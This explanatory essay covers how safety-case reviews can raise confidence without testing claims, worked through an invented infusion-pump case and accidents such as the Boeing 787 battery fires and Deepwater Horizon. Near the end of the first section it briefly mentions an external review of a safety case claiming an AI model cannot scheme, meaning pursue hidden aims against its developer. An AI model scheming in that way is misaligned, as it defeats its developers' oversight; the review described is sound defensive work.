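# Ritual challenge of safety cases: reviews that raise confidence without testing the claims

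## What is a safety case, and what should a challenge to it do?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, customer or senior manager relies on it to decide whether to allow that use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to a series of disasters: the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and defence industries now use safety cases. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which includes arguments about security or reliability.

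Compliance with a standard is an older way of showing that a system is safe. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. A safety case has to supply the rationale. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) considers this explicit argument the main novelty of safety cases. Writing the argument down lets other people look for flaws in it.

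### A safety case for an infusion pump

Rushby divides a case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. An invented example shows how the parts fit. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its maker wants hospitals to use it on ordinary wards, and writes a safety case whose top claim is that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. No single test can settle that, so the case breaks the top claim into three smaller ones:

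- The pump refuses any rate above the safe limit for the drug. The evidence is a report of tests in which engineers typed in excessive rates.
- If a fault makes the motor run too fast, an alarm sounds and a nurse stops the pump before the dose becomes dangerous. The evidence is a bench test of the alarm and an analysis of how much drug flows in the meantime.
- No other credible route leads to an overdose. The evidence is the record of a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the pump could do harm.

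The argument connects these. If wrong settings and motor faults are the only routes to an overdose, and the pump blocks one while the alarm and the nurse block the other, then the top claim holds. Rushby expects a case to support its top claim strongly but not to prove it, because engineers have to think of every circumstance a system could meet, with limited time and money.

Three parties deal with the safety case. The author is a safety engineer at the pump's maker. The challenger is the person or body that makes a challenge, meaning an organised attempt to find out whether a claim in the safety case is false or unsupported. In this example, the challenger is an engineer from another division who did not work on the pump. Hawkins would accept this engineer as independent, since he allows reviewers to work for the same company and asks only that they took no active part in developing the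 case. The approver, here a hospital's medical devices committee, uses the safety case to decide whether hospitals may use the system.

Safety cases need a challenger because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion already reached and to overlook what contradicts it. A safety case author starts from a conclusion that the employer would like to be true. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Hawkins wants authors to challenge their own argument as they build it, in addition to independent review. He argues that if challenge comes only at the end, authors focus on the positive side until then, and the faults that reviewers find are expensive to fix.

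### One comment, from the log to closure

The challenger reads the second part of the pump's case and writes: "The analysis assumes that a nurse hears the alarm." A coordinator enters the comment in the review log as number 14. It is now a finding, which means a defeater that a challenger has formally raised and that someone must answer. (A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the safety case.)

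A week later the author replies that the alarm meets the loudness requirement in the relevant standard, and adds a sentence to the case that lists the nurse's hearing as an assumption. The challenger, who has thirty other comments to get through, accepts the reply. The coordinator marks number 14 as closed, which records the decision that it needs no further action. When the devices committee meets, it receives a table of 31 findings, all closed, and its members become more confident in the pump.

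Everything in the reply is true, but nobody has found out whether a nurse at the far end of a ward at night can hear the pump's alarm with a door shut and two other alarms going. The pump and the calculation haven't changed. The new sentence in the case is more or less the challenger's comment, relabelled as an assumption.

### Where a defeater can strike

It helps to ask what kind of doubt number 14 was. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write a typical step in a safety case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C the claim, and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The dots matter, because nobody can ever list all the exceptions. The three researchers sort defeaters by what they attack, and take one of their three kinds from Prakken, in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*,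 who separates attacks on a conclusion, on an inference and on a premise. Applied to the pump, the scheme looks like this:

| Defeater | Strikes at | Example from the pump | If the defeater is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim | A trial ward reports a dangerous overdose | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | the inference | The alarm sounds and no nurse hears it | The evidence stands, but the claim no longer follows from it |
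| Undermining | the evidence | The bench test used a louder speaker than the one on sale | The support is gone, though the claim could still be true |

Number 14 is an undercutting defeater. The challenger accepted that the alarm sounds but doubted that a nurse would come as a result. The author answered with a fact about loudness, which strengthens the evidence that the alarm works but does very little to support the inference. A reader who sees only "closed" in the log can't tell that the answer didn't address the challenge.

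Rushby recommends that every reasoning step be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true the larger one must be true. Under that rule the author could not move straight from "the alarm sounds" to "a nurse stops the pump". The case would need a separate claim that a nurse hears the alarm, with its own evidence, which would have exposed the gap earlier. Rushby concedes that an author can never be sure of having listed every condition, but thinks that an author who says "this is where we make our stand" gives reviewers something definite to attack. That seems right for cases like the pump's, where the missing condition was easy to state once somebody had thought of it, but the rule helps less with conditions that nobody thinks of.

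In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say that investigating a defeater, or doubt about the case, should lead to one of two outcomes. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the case's author must change the argument, and perhaps the system too, unless someone explicitly accepts the flaw as a small enough residual risk. If the investigation refutes it, the author must provide a supporting argument that shows the doubt is false. Their software treats the case as unfinished until one of these happens.

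Hawkins is more concrete and lists five possible answers to a challenge. For number 14 they might run as follows:

- Rebuttal: measurements from real wards show that nurses hear the alarm and arrive in time.
- Change: the maker redesigns the pump so that it stops by itself when it detects the fault.
- Confidence argument: the author shows why the response times in the analysis deserve trust, for instance by setting out who collected them and how.
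- Operational argument: the hospital undertakes to keep a nurse within earshot, and audits whether it does.
- Monitoring: the pump records the delay between alarm and response, so that slow responses come to light.

The author's reply about loudness is worded as a rebuttal, but it answers a doubt that nobody had raised. In Hawkins's own insulin pump example, one challenge does change the case. Allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps show that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the case's author adds the hazard and a new claim about it. This example is also constructed, so it illustrates a working challenge but gives no evidence of how often one happens.

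### What practitioners do

The best available account of everyday practice comes from Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* They emailed 29 people from their own professional networks. Twenty-five replied, 21 of those had the required experience of real industrial cases, and 19 gave an interview. Those interviewed averaged 16 years in systems assurance, and most worked in North America. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only five had acted as approver, so the study provides much more evidence about how people produce and review cases than about how they use them to make decisions.

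All 19 participants used some form of peer or independent review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists drawn from standards or experience. But "review" can mean different things. Five participants described checking step by step whether an argument's premises support each conclusion, and they usually contrasted this with reviews of spelling, notation or style. One participant thought the field puts "more store than I'm comfortable with" in peer review.

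One participant's organisation had written safety cases for successive releases of a product before it first looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. It found about 25 problems it had not seen before, and about a dozen were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a product can go through several safety cases and still have serious gaps.

Thirteen participants named the extra work as a barrier, and 12 named the lack of usable guidance. Ten said that results are hard to interpret, mainly when a method expresses confidence as a number. Seven pointed to safety culture, saying that people avoid confidence assessments because they take effort and may turn up more work. Users of defeaters also had difficulty knowing when to stop looking for them. Some observed that an author can reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which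 fills the case with answered doubts and may raise confidence artificially.

Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had a positive impact on their projects. That figure deserves little weight, because they were judging their own work and the interview included no question about how often a review exposed a serious flaw or what happened to the flaw afterwards. When asked what they did with the results, 14 mentioned communicating with interested parties, eight fixing problems and six supporting a decision to deploy. The questions were open, so participants may also do things they didn't mention. Diemert and colleagues rule out statistical conclusions about practitioners in general.

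### Ritual challenge, and four things it is not

A ritual challenge raises confidence in a safety case even though it had little chance of exposing a false claim, or of changing anything if it did. The pump review was one if its handling of number 14 was typical. The challenger found a real gap, but the process gave the finding almost no chance of changing anything. In other reviews, the challengers have too little time, knowledge or access to find the gap at all. A ritual challenge does not require bad faith, since the author, the challenger and the committee may all have believed that they were doing their jobs.

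Poor records make the problem harder to see. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which leaves room to game audits and project false confidence. They recommend keeping the full exchange between challenger and author as well as each defeater's status. They base their warning on the literature and their own experience of building cases, and did not observe any audits being gamed. Their recommendation would help in the pump example, because the exchange over number 14 shows what is missing from the status "closed".

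Omitting the challenge is a different failure. If the committee received the pump's case with an empty review log, it would know that nobody had checked the argument and could discount it accordingly. After a ritual challenge, the committee gives the argument credit for a check that was hardly worth anything.

An honest challenge that finds nothing is harder to tell from a ritual one, because both can leave the same record. Suppose the challenger had spent several nights on wards timing how quickly nurses respond, and every response was fast enough. The log would again show no open findings. The difference is that this challenge could have revealed slow responses. How much confidence such a result justifies is a separate question, but even a good search that finds nothing does not show that a case is flawless. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) blurs this point. It sets out a scheme for language models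 to review safety cases automatically, and when the reviewing model finds no issues, the instructions call for a score and a description of why the case is "perfect".

Sometimes an approver knowingly overrules a correct finding. The committee might read number 14, accept that nurses will miss some alarms, and approve the pump anyway because the old pumps are worse. That may be a bad decision, but the challenge has done what it can, which is to show the doubt to the people deciding.

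Finally, engineers can attack the system instead of the argument. They might jam the pump's motor or feed it corrupted settings to see whether it overdoses a dummy patient. If it does, they have rebutted the top claim. If it does not, they still have not answered the question about the nurse. A challenge to the argument examines the reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a challenge to a case that an AI model cannot scheme, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims against its developer's wishes. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, considered the logic of every element, criticised each other's work and listed their doubts as defeaters. A desk review of this kind could find the gap in the pump's case, but someone would still have to go to a ward to learn whether nurses hear the alarm.

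## When does surviving a challenge count as evidence?

The committee in the pump example became more confident because it saw 31 findings, all closed. That result was evidence of safety only if a review of a dangerous pump would have been less likely to produce it.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe safety work that fails in this way. They call an activity probatively blind when the confidence people draw from it is out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The label applies to one activity, carried out by particular people at a particular time, and not to a technique. The same kind of analysis can be informative in one project and blind in another. Their definition has three elements:

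- Someone carries out a specific safety activity. A review that nobody held cannot be blind.
- People intend the activity to provide new information about safety, or believe that it does. A poster campaign normally falls outside the definition.
- The organisation's belief about safety does not change as a result. Only beliefs that influence the key decision makers count, so an engineer's private worry is not a change if it never reaches them.

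Rae and Alexander have a separate category, "neither blind nor safe", for activities that make people aware of a problem they then fail to respond to. A committee that knowingly overrules finding 14 belongs in this category.

The definition leaves out whether the belief was correct, because people can usually judge that only in hindsight. This makes it usable before an accident, when nobody knows for certain whether the system is safe.

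It also has a drawback, because it classifies any sound review of a safe system as blind if the decision makers already believed the system was safe. In the honest version of the pump challenge, the ward study found that every nurse responded fast enough. The committee believed that the pump was safe before the study, and it still does. Someone carried out a specific activity, everyone expected it to provide information, and no belief changed, so the study was blind by the three elements, even though it was about as good a check of the claim as anyone could make.

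The problem does not arise in Rae and Alexander's own study. They examined four accidents or groups of accidents, among them the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and counted only activities that the accident documents linked to a cause. In each case there was a problem to find, so an activity that left beliefs unchanged had missed it. But they also want to study ordinary work, where they expect the absence of changed belief to reveal probative blindness. Without an accident, a belief may be unchanged either because the activity could not have found the problem or because there was no problem.

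One phrase in their paper suggests a way out. They define blindness by "the inability of an activity to cause any change in belief", which concerns what the activity could have done. But their three elements and their method for sorting cases record only what it did.

### Would a false claim have passed too?

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that we have evidence for a claim only if someone has done something to rule out the ways it could be false. If the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". A claim passes what she calls a severe test when the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim had been false.

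GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787 airliner, ran a check that fails this condition. It put each battery through a CT scan to look for debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected less than one percent. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution settings made both kinds of defect impossible to see, as Rae and Alexander report. When the investigators took apart batteries from aircraft in service, they found many defects. Passing the scan was therefore no evidence that a battery was free of debris or wrinkles.

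Severity depends on the claim and the result as well as on the test. Suppose the hospital needs a nurse to arrive in time for at least 95% of the pump's alarms. The challenger sets off 60 alarms at random times on typical wards, and a nurse arrives in time for all of them. If the true rate were just under 95%, the probability of this result would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and at lower rates it would be lower still. A hospital that missed the requirement would therefore very probably have shown at least one late response. With only ten alarms, the probability would be about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so a perfect result would be weak evidence. The 60 alarms are also weak evidence for a stricter claim that nurses arrive in time for 99% of alarms, since a hospital just short of that rate would still pass 55% of the time.

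The author's reply to number 14 was that the alarm meets the loudness standard. This does not test whether nurses come, because the author could have said it even if they never did.

Judging the ward study by severity removes the difficulty. The committee's belief did not change, but it would have changed if nurses had been slow, so the study does not count as blind. Like Rae and Alexander's definition, severity has the advantage that nobody has to know whether the claim is true, but it does require knowing how the challenge would have turned out if the claim were false. This takes simple arithmetic for counted alarms, but an estimate for an engineer reading an argument at a desk.

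### How much a clean result is worth

Mayo's severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. An approver would like to know that probability too, but it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes this point about commercial aircraft. Testing alone could not establish the reliability these systems need, because it would take well over 100 years of continuous operation even with 1,000 copies on test. But engineers already have some confidence in a system before they test it. If they are 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, testing has to address only the remaining 5% of doubt.

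A simple model applies the same reasoning to the challenge of a safety case. The model does not come from the safety literature, and its numbers are only illustrations. It needs two quantities:

- The detection probability, d, is the chance that the challenge raises a serious flaw if there is one.
- The follow-through probability, b, is the chance that a correct finding changes the argument, the system or the decision.

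Call a result clean if the case reaches the approver with no open findings and nothing of substance altered. To stop a flawed case, the challenger has to raise the flaw and the finding has to have an effect, which happens with probability d·b. A flawed case therefore comes through clean with probability 1 − d·b. Assume for now that a sound case always comes through clean. By Bayes' rule, the approver should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by

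1 / (1 − d·b).

An approver who starts out 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. The table shows where a clean result should leave this approver.

| d | b | d·b | Odds multiplied by | Confidence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 81.5% |

In the bottom row, an excellent challenger finds nine out of ten serious flaws, but the organisation acts on only one correct finding in ten. A clean result then raises confidence in the claim by only 1.5 percentage points. An approver can usually see how qualified the challenger is but not what happens to the findings. If the approver therefore assumes that d·b is 0.9, their confidence after a clean result will be 97.6%, which is 16 points too high. They will think the chance of a false claim is 2.4% when it is 18.5%, nearly eight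 times as high.

In the model, acting on more of the correct findings would help more than improving the challenger. Replacing the excellent challenger in the bottom row with a perfect one would raise the figure from 81.5% to 81.6%. If the organisation acted on half of the correct findings instead, the figure would rise to 87.9%.

The formula has several limits. Challengers sometimes force changes on a sound case, and if this happens with probability f, the multiplier becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d·b). In the bottom row, an f of 9% is enough to make a clean result worthless as evidence. The formula also uses one value of b for every flaw, although an organisation that corrects every mislabelled diagram may still resist a finding that would delay the product by a year. The relevant b is the one for flaws that ought to stop the approval. The formula doesn't cover a case that the author repaired after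 a correct finding, because that case is not clean in the sense used here. Ordinary review logs don't show d or b, so measuring them takes deliberate work, such as planting errors to see how many the reviewers find.

### Three reviews on top of one battery test

Organisations often respond to doubt about a review by adding another. In the model, three independent clean reviews that each have a d·b of 0.5 multiply the odds by eight, which raises the approver's confidence from 80% to 97%. In practice the gain can be far smaller, as the Boeing 787 battery shows.

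On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed in flight on an All Nippon Airways 787, and the crew made an emergency landing. In both aircraft, a short circuit inside one cell set off thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that spread to neighboring cells.

GS Yuasa had tested this possibility in November 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the damaged cell heated up, smoke came out of the cell and the battery case, and the neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. GS Yuasa also had more than 14,000 cells of similar design in use, and none had gone into thermal runaway. From the test and this service record, Boeing concluded that a short circuit would release smoke that the aircraft's ventilation could handle.

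The nail test was not a severe test of that conclusion. Rae and Alexander quote the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) on its weaknesses: GS Yuasa did not run it at the battery's maximum operating temperature, used a development unit instead of the final design, and did not fully reproduce how the battery is installed in the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, Japanese investigators judged the original tests insufficient, mainly because the tests did not simulate realistic operation.

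Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, then used GS Yuasa's figures in its failure analyses. Boeing reviewed that work and used it in its own safety assessment. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, reviewed Boeing's assessment, three companies had already found the battery safe. Rae and Alexander call this an inverted pyramid, because each layer endorsed the one below and all of them depended on a single documented nail test.

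Rae and Alexander give the predicted rate of a cell venting with smoke as less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two events occurred in the first 52,000 hours, or one per 26,000, nearly 400,000 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if the prediction had been a thousand times higher, the observed rate would have exceeded it several hundredfold. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* includes in its probable cause Boeing's failure to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this during certification.

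The reviewers worked for different organisations, so they were independent in the usual sense, but they all assumed that a short circuit would stay within one cell. To model the effect of a shared assumption, suppose the approver is 80% confident, and half of the remaining doubt concerns an assumption that no reviewer tests. Each review has a d·b of 0.5 for the other flaws and zero for a flaw in that assumption.

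| Clean reviews | Confidence if each review can find any flaw | Confidence if half the doubt lies in an untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 87.7% |
| Very many | close to 100% | never above 88.9% |

In the right-hand column, extra reviews soon stop helping. Repeating the nail test once under realistic conditions would have provided more evidence than rereading the analysis any number of times.

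Rae and Alexander selected the 787 because the safety work had failed, and they accepted the causal claims in the accident reports at face value. This single case shows that several competent organisations can pass along the same untested assumption, but not how often they do.

### Credit for answered doubts

A challenge is worth something because it might have stopped a flawed case. Some safety engineers also want to give a case credit for each defeater its author has answered. Diemert and colleagues describe two positions on this. On the deductive view, answering a defeater only restores confidence to what it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the defeasible view, finding and answering the defeater raises confidence above that level.

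Each view fits a different situation. Suppose the committee is 80% confident in the pump, and 5 points of its 20% doubt come from a vague worry that nurses may not respond. If the ward study removes that worry completely, confidence should rise to 80/95, or 84.2%, which matches the defeasible view. But suppose the committee had never thought about nurses. Then its 80% was too high, number 14 should have lowered it, and a good answer only brings it back to 80%. In both situations, the gain depends on how much doubt there was and how much of it the answer removed, not on how many doubts the author has answered.

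A better argument for extra credit is that a long list of well-answered defeaters suggests that somebody searched hard, and therefore that d was high. This inference holds only if the defeaters are serious.

Goodenough and colleagues turn the defeasible view into a score. They follow Francis Bacon and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who held that support for a hypothesis grows as people eliminate reasons to doubt it (defeaters), rather than as they collect favourable instances. If an author has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of i/n. A score of 2/4 means that two of four defeaters have been eliminated. It is not a fraction and cannot be reduced to 1/2.

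One worked example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One test runs three of the blocks successfully, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. If every block ran successfully, then by definition no block contains such an error, so the one undercutting defeater is eliminated too. The fourth block is still untested, and three doubts about the evidence remain: whether the engineers judged success correctly, whether the results belong to the current version, and whether the record of which blocks ran is right. The claim scores 4/8 because four of the eight defeaters have been eliminated.

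Goodenough and colleagues prefer this score to an ordinary probability because it shows much more about what a test accomplished. If one block in a thousand contains a gross error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of gross errors before anyone tests it, and the test raises this only to 99.9%. The same test raises the score for the rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. Like Mayo, they want to measure how thoroughly someone has probed a claim. Repeating a test that has already eliminated its defeater does not raise the score.

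Adding easy objections also raises the score. Suppose a case for the pump has ten defeaters, of which the author has resolved eight. The two open ones are whether nurses hear the alarm and whether the bench test used the right speaker. Somebody then adds twenty token objections, for example that the test report contains a typing error or that the engineer's stopwatch was slow. The author resolves all twenty without addressing the two main doubts, and 8 of 10 becomes 28 of 30. As a percentage, the score rises from 80% to 93%, although the pump is no safer.

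Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading the score this way. They point out that defeaters are not equally likely, and that the same test of the same program scores 3/4 if the author counts blocks of code but 1/2 if the author counts paths through it, even though one doubt is left in both cases.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, argues that the problem is more basic and comes from a change to Cohen's idea. Cohen ordered his tests, starting with those most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis at level four has therefore survived everything that one at level three has, and more. The levels are ranks, which cannot be added up or compared between different kinds of claim. The score for safety cases drops the order and counts every defeater as one unit. Under Cohen's rules, the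 twenty token objections would not raise the case's level, because they would come last and the case would already have stopped at the objection about the nurse.

Graydon illustrates the problem with two doubts about a software test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Each counts as one defeater, though only the first deserves an engineer's time.

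In later work that Graydon discusses, Goodenough's group replied that developers would not pad a case with trivial defeaters, just as they would not list far-fetched hazards to make a system look safer. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt into different numbers of defeaters. He accepts that most defeaters might be similar enough for the count to work, but knows of no study that has checked. Developers also seem most likely to pad a case when their managers want to see a high proportion of closed findings, which is also when a ritual challenge is most likely.

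Duan and colleagues go further in treating the count as a quantity. In their proposal, as Graydon describes it, 8/10 expresses more confidence than 4/5 because the author found and resolved more doubts. They convert the counts of resolved and open defeaters into the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. For the padded pump case, the mean of that curve would rise from 0.80 to 0.93.

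The defeater count is one of many attempts to quantify confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve others, most of which use Bayesian networks or related theories of evidence to calculate confidence in the top claim from numbers assigned to the evidence. Proponents had usually supported their technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, then looked for inputs that gave implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. They accept that an imperfect technique might still beat the alternatives on average, but showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Until this is shown, they advise against using such techniques to help decide whether a critical system enters service.

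Their standard also applies to the model with d and b. Nobody has validated the model, and an approver who typed in guesses and reported 97.6% would be making the mistake they describe. It is safer to use the model to see which facts matter, such as what happens to findings after somebody raises them, than to produce figures for an approval.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, conclude that no single measure can express confidence in a case. They calculate probabilities only for arguments that have already passed a yes-or-no check of their logic, which they say avoids some difficulties of purely numerical methods. They assess defeaters separately, and they want the case's author to record every remaining doubt with its likelihood and consequences. In the padded pump case, the committee would then see the doubts about the nurse and the speaker, whatever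 the author had done about the stopwatch.

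## How can a finding be closed while the argument stays the same?

An organisation can answer every finding and still act on almost none. The pump safety case's author closed comment 14, about whether a nurse hears the alarm, with a reply about how loud the alarm is. At least seven other replies would also have closed it. Each of them is sometimes the right reply, so a challenger who objects can look unreasonable.

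### Seven ways to close number 14

There seems to be no agreed rule for telling good uses of these replies from bad ones. The conditions suggested for each come from reasoning about what a safety case is for, and nobody has tested them.

The author could reword the claim. "A nurse stops the pump before the dose becomes dangerous" becomes "the alarm gives a nurse the opportunity to stop the pump", which the bench test supports well. Narrowing a claim is good practice when the original went further than the evidence, provided the author then checks everything that depended on it. In this case the top claim depended on it, and an opportunity to stop the pump does not prevent an overdose. The author would therefore have to weaken the top claim as well, and the devices committee would have to see the weaker version before deciding.

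A reply can also cite another document, such as the hospital's alarm policy. That is a proper answer if the policy includes data on how quickly nurses respond to similar alarms on similar wards, and if somebody has read it with the challenger's question in mind. If the policy only requires nurses to respond promptly, the author is still assuming that they do.

Deferring the question to a later phase is often unavoidable. The maker can't time nurses' responses to a pump that no ward has used yet, so it may promise to time them in a trial. That promise is useful if the committee approves only the trial, a named person runs it, and ordinary wards get the pump only after the results are in. Otherwise the maker sells the pump before measuring response times, and may never measure them.

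The maker might rule number 14 out of scope, arguing that staffing is the hospital's business. Every safety case needs a boundary, and a pump maker can't cover everything that happens on a ward. But this maker's argument relies on the nurse as a safeguard. The maker can leave the doubt about the nurse to the hospital only if the hospital knows about it and has agreed to deal with it. If each side assumes the other is dealing with the doubt, it will go unaddressed.

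Someone may close a finding by accepting the risk. The approver, or anyone the approver has authorised, can legitimately do this if they know roughly how large the risk is and record why they find it tolerable. An entry by the author that reads "low risk, accepted" meets neither condition. Nobody has measured how often nurses miss the pump's alarm, so the author would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

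Asking the challenger to prove danger reverses the burden of proof. An author who replies "please provide evidence that nurses fail to hear the alarm" is asking an engineer with no access to a ward to show that the pump is unsafe, when it is the author's job to show that it is safe. The author may reasonably ask why a doubt deserves attention, because otherwise anyone could block a product with an invented possibility, such as the random memory errors in Graydon's example. For number 14, a closed door and two other alarms are enough reason to take the doubt seriously.

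The team could also repeat a test until it passes. Suppose engineers set off ten alarms, a nurse comes late to two of them, and the team decides that the ward was unusually busy and runs the test again. Repeating a test is right when engineers have found a real fault in it, would have looked just as hard for a fault after a good result, and report every run. Otherwise, enough repeats will probably produce a pass even if the claim is false. If nurses arrive in time for only 80% of alarms, they will be in time for all ten in about 11% of tests. A team that runs the test up to ten times and reports only a pass will have one to report about 68% of the time.

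### Sixteen safety checks before four accidents

Most of these replies appear in the accidents that Rae and Alexander examined for probative blindness, in which safety work gives people more confidence than it justifies. Their four cases were the Boeing 787 batteries, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people, and Australia's Home Insulation Program, a 2009 stimulus scheme. Four installers, all young men new to the trade, died under that program. Two of them were electrocuted because of metal staples in foil insulation.

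For each accident, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities described in the official reports and supporting documents. They then checked whether each activity's failure had another explanation: nobody had carried it out, it had alarmed people but they failed to respond, nobody had expected it to reveal anything, or it had no bearing on the accident. Sixteen activities fitted none of these explanations. They labelled every passage about these sixteen and grouped the labels into themes, which gave them four mechanisms by which an activity leaves beliefs unchanged and seven conditions that seem to encourage this.

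The method can't detect recklessness, because a manager who knew the truth and went ahead acts the same as one who held a false belief. Rae and Alexander therefore assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so any recklessness in the four cases would appear as blindness.

One mechanism is that the analysis misses the hazard. Engineers had produced a 472-page risk assessment for just the control system of Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency. The preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not cover. In Australia, officials had heard about poor training and competence before their risk workshops but left both out of the finished risk register. Barton and Rae estimated that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that safety work missed but could reasonably have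 been expected to find. Missing the hazard leaves no finding to close, so in the earlier model this mechanism lowers d, the chance that a challenge raises a serious flaw.

The other mechanisms lower b, the chance that a correct finding has any effect. People often blame the test for a bad result. A laboratory tested the cement for Deepwater Horizon's well four times. The first three tests showed that the mixture was unstable, but the people responsible attributed those results to problems with the tests. The fourth test finished after the cement was already in the well.

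The crew then checked whether the cement had sealed the well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe three times. It should have stayed low if the seal was good, but it rose each time. The crew thought pressure in the surrounding pipe was squeezing the drill pipe, which they called a "bladder effect". They next watched a smaller pipe, the kill line, where the pressure stayed low, and counted the test as passed. Using the kill line was a valid procedure, and the latest drilling permit specified it, but it made sense only when both pipes were at the same pressure. The drill pipe was at high pressure throughout. Switching to an approved method can be a good reason to repeat a test, but the crew overlooked the condition that made the method informative.

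People also examine bad news more strictly than good news. A manager may reject an unfavourable analysis, reinterpret it, or ask for a second opinion and give it more weight without a technical reason. Any of these would be sound practice if the manager treated favourable analyses the same way. Psychologists have shown this asymmetry in other settings, but Rae and Alexander concede that nobody had directly studied it in how people interpret safety information. They infer it from accident reports.

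Finally, uncertainty can disappear when a result passes from one group to the next. Officials running the insulation program worried about "fraud", a word that at first covered untrained installers and bad workmanship. By the time auditors acted on the concern, the word meant financial fraud, which they looked for mainly in paperwork. They inspected less than one percent of the installations in the first phase. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths from foil insulation in New Zealand, but the written summaries reduced such discussions to short items about training.

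### When compliance takes over

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions under which these mechanisms are likely to operate. Each has at least one example in their four accidents.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe strongly that the system is safe | On the day of the blowout, a ceremony on Deepwater Horizon marked seven years without a lost-time accident |
| The aim shifts from safety to compliance | The rig sent home a team that could have made a further check of the cement, because of a general decision tree |
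| Success means finding no problems | Analysts had to demonstrate that the 787's battery met strict numerical targets |
| Decision makers want certainty and closure | A minister heard of a "comprehensive" insulation risk assessment, but not that officials had identified the risks themselves |
| People lack the capacity to do the work well | The engineer who modelled the damage to Columbia had used the software only twice before |
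| Safety work is separate from design or operations | Officials invited no electricians to the consultation on home insulation |
| Responding to a problem would be hard | Officials treated the insulation program's start date as fixed |

The shift from safety to compliance is especially relevant to closure because compliance is easier for the author to achieve than safety. For the pump's author, the easier target was the loudness standard. An organisation can show that it held a review much more easily than it can show that the review made anything safer, so managers come to track whether people have completed the activity. Wastell, whom Rae and Alexander quote, wrote in 1996 that a design method can become "an irrational ritual" that makes designers feel secure while they lose touch with the task.

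In an extreme example of this, officials running the insulation program hired an outside firm to help assess the risks. The firm later said it had only run the process and that the department had identified the risks. The department said it was no expert and had hired the firm for its expertise. Both had taken part in the workshops and could point to a finished risk register. The minister told the inquiry he had not asked how large the remaining risk was, because his briefing went on to describe how officials proposed to manage it.

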